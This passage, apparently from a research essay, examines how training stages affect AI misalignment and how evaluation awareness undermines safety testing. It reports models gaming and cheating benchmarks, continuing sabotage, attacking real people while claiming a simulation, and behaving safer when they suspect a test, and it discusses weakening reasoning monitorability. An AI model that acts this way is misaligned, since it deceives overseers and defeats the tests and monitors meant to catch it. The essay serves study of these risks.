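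The earlier interventions had much larger effects, but the table doesn't show that preference optimization is weaker, because the training data also differed in content. The pretraining documents were about deception and power-seeking, while the SFT and DPO safety data were mostly about harmful requests from users. None of these studies tested the same lessons in all three formats, as documents, SFT examples and preference pairs. The mismatch supports the skeptic's second premise in a different way, since a standard open recipe with 26,000 safety pairs mostly left out the situations the test covered. Training on it slightly raised misalignment in the model that had started at 9%.

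A model whose pretraining included extra text about misaligned AI had the highest misalignment rate as a base model, at 51%, but after SFT and DPO its rate was lower than that of the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training can target a bad behavior more easily once the model has learned to represent it. If so, a base model's misalignment rate is a poor predictor of how the model will respond to preference training.

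Intervening earlier doesn't have to mean retraining from scratch. Adding the text only in the last 10% of base-model training gave most of the benefit, and the method lowered scores on general capability tests by at most 4 percentage points. Google DeepMind's SFT-only Gemini models, which behaved much like the production versions, also suggest that much of a model's safety is in place before the later stages. But Tice's team measured choices between two written options, which is very different from observing an agent's actions over a long task.

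### When a model suspects a test

All this evidence comes from tests, and even ideal tests provide little information about rare failures. If a model never misbehaves in 3,000 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 at the 95% confidence level. This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in real use.

Suppose a model acts unsafely 1% of the time when it suspects it is being tested and 20% of the time when it doesn't. If it is suspicious in 90% of test runs, evaluators will measure an unsafe rate of 2.9%. If it is suspicious in only 10% of real tasks, its unsafe rate in real use will be 18.1%.

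Preference training can't easily prevent a model from being safe only when it suspects a test. If every training prompt looks like a test, such a model will give the same responses and earn the same reward as one that is safe everywhere.

Recent models recognize many tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, cites figures from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge working with interpretability tools concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made the behavior better or worse. Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI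 is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

Telling a model that its behavior is being measured can greatly change that behavior. In a small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), one added sentence told Anthropic's models that a coding environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's fell from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the findings very tentative, and this comparison used only one environment. Fable 5.2 also had by far the lowest cheating rate on the wider benchmark, but it still exploited flaws in a more ordinary programming task.

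A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always look safer than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's agent safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose raised its score, and giving it a false purpose lowered it. This may be consistent with the Fable result, because the sentence added there also revealed that the benchmark measured behavior.

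During a cybersecurity test at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating such behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation.

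Good behavior is harder to interpret. UK AISI tested whether models acting as AI research agents would continue an attempt at sabotage. Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. Opus 4.7 might have a stronger disposition against sabotage, or might be better at recognizing the test. UK AISI advises caution about these results because models increasingly recognize evaluations and the tests cover only some kinds of misalignment.

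Evaluators can look for suspicion in a model's written reasoning and discount the runs where they find it, but this works only if the reasoning keeps revealing what drives the behavior. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving model are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. If models stop writing down their suspicions, evaluators will find it harder to tell which safe runs to discount.
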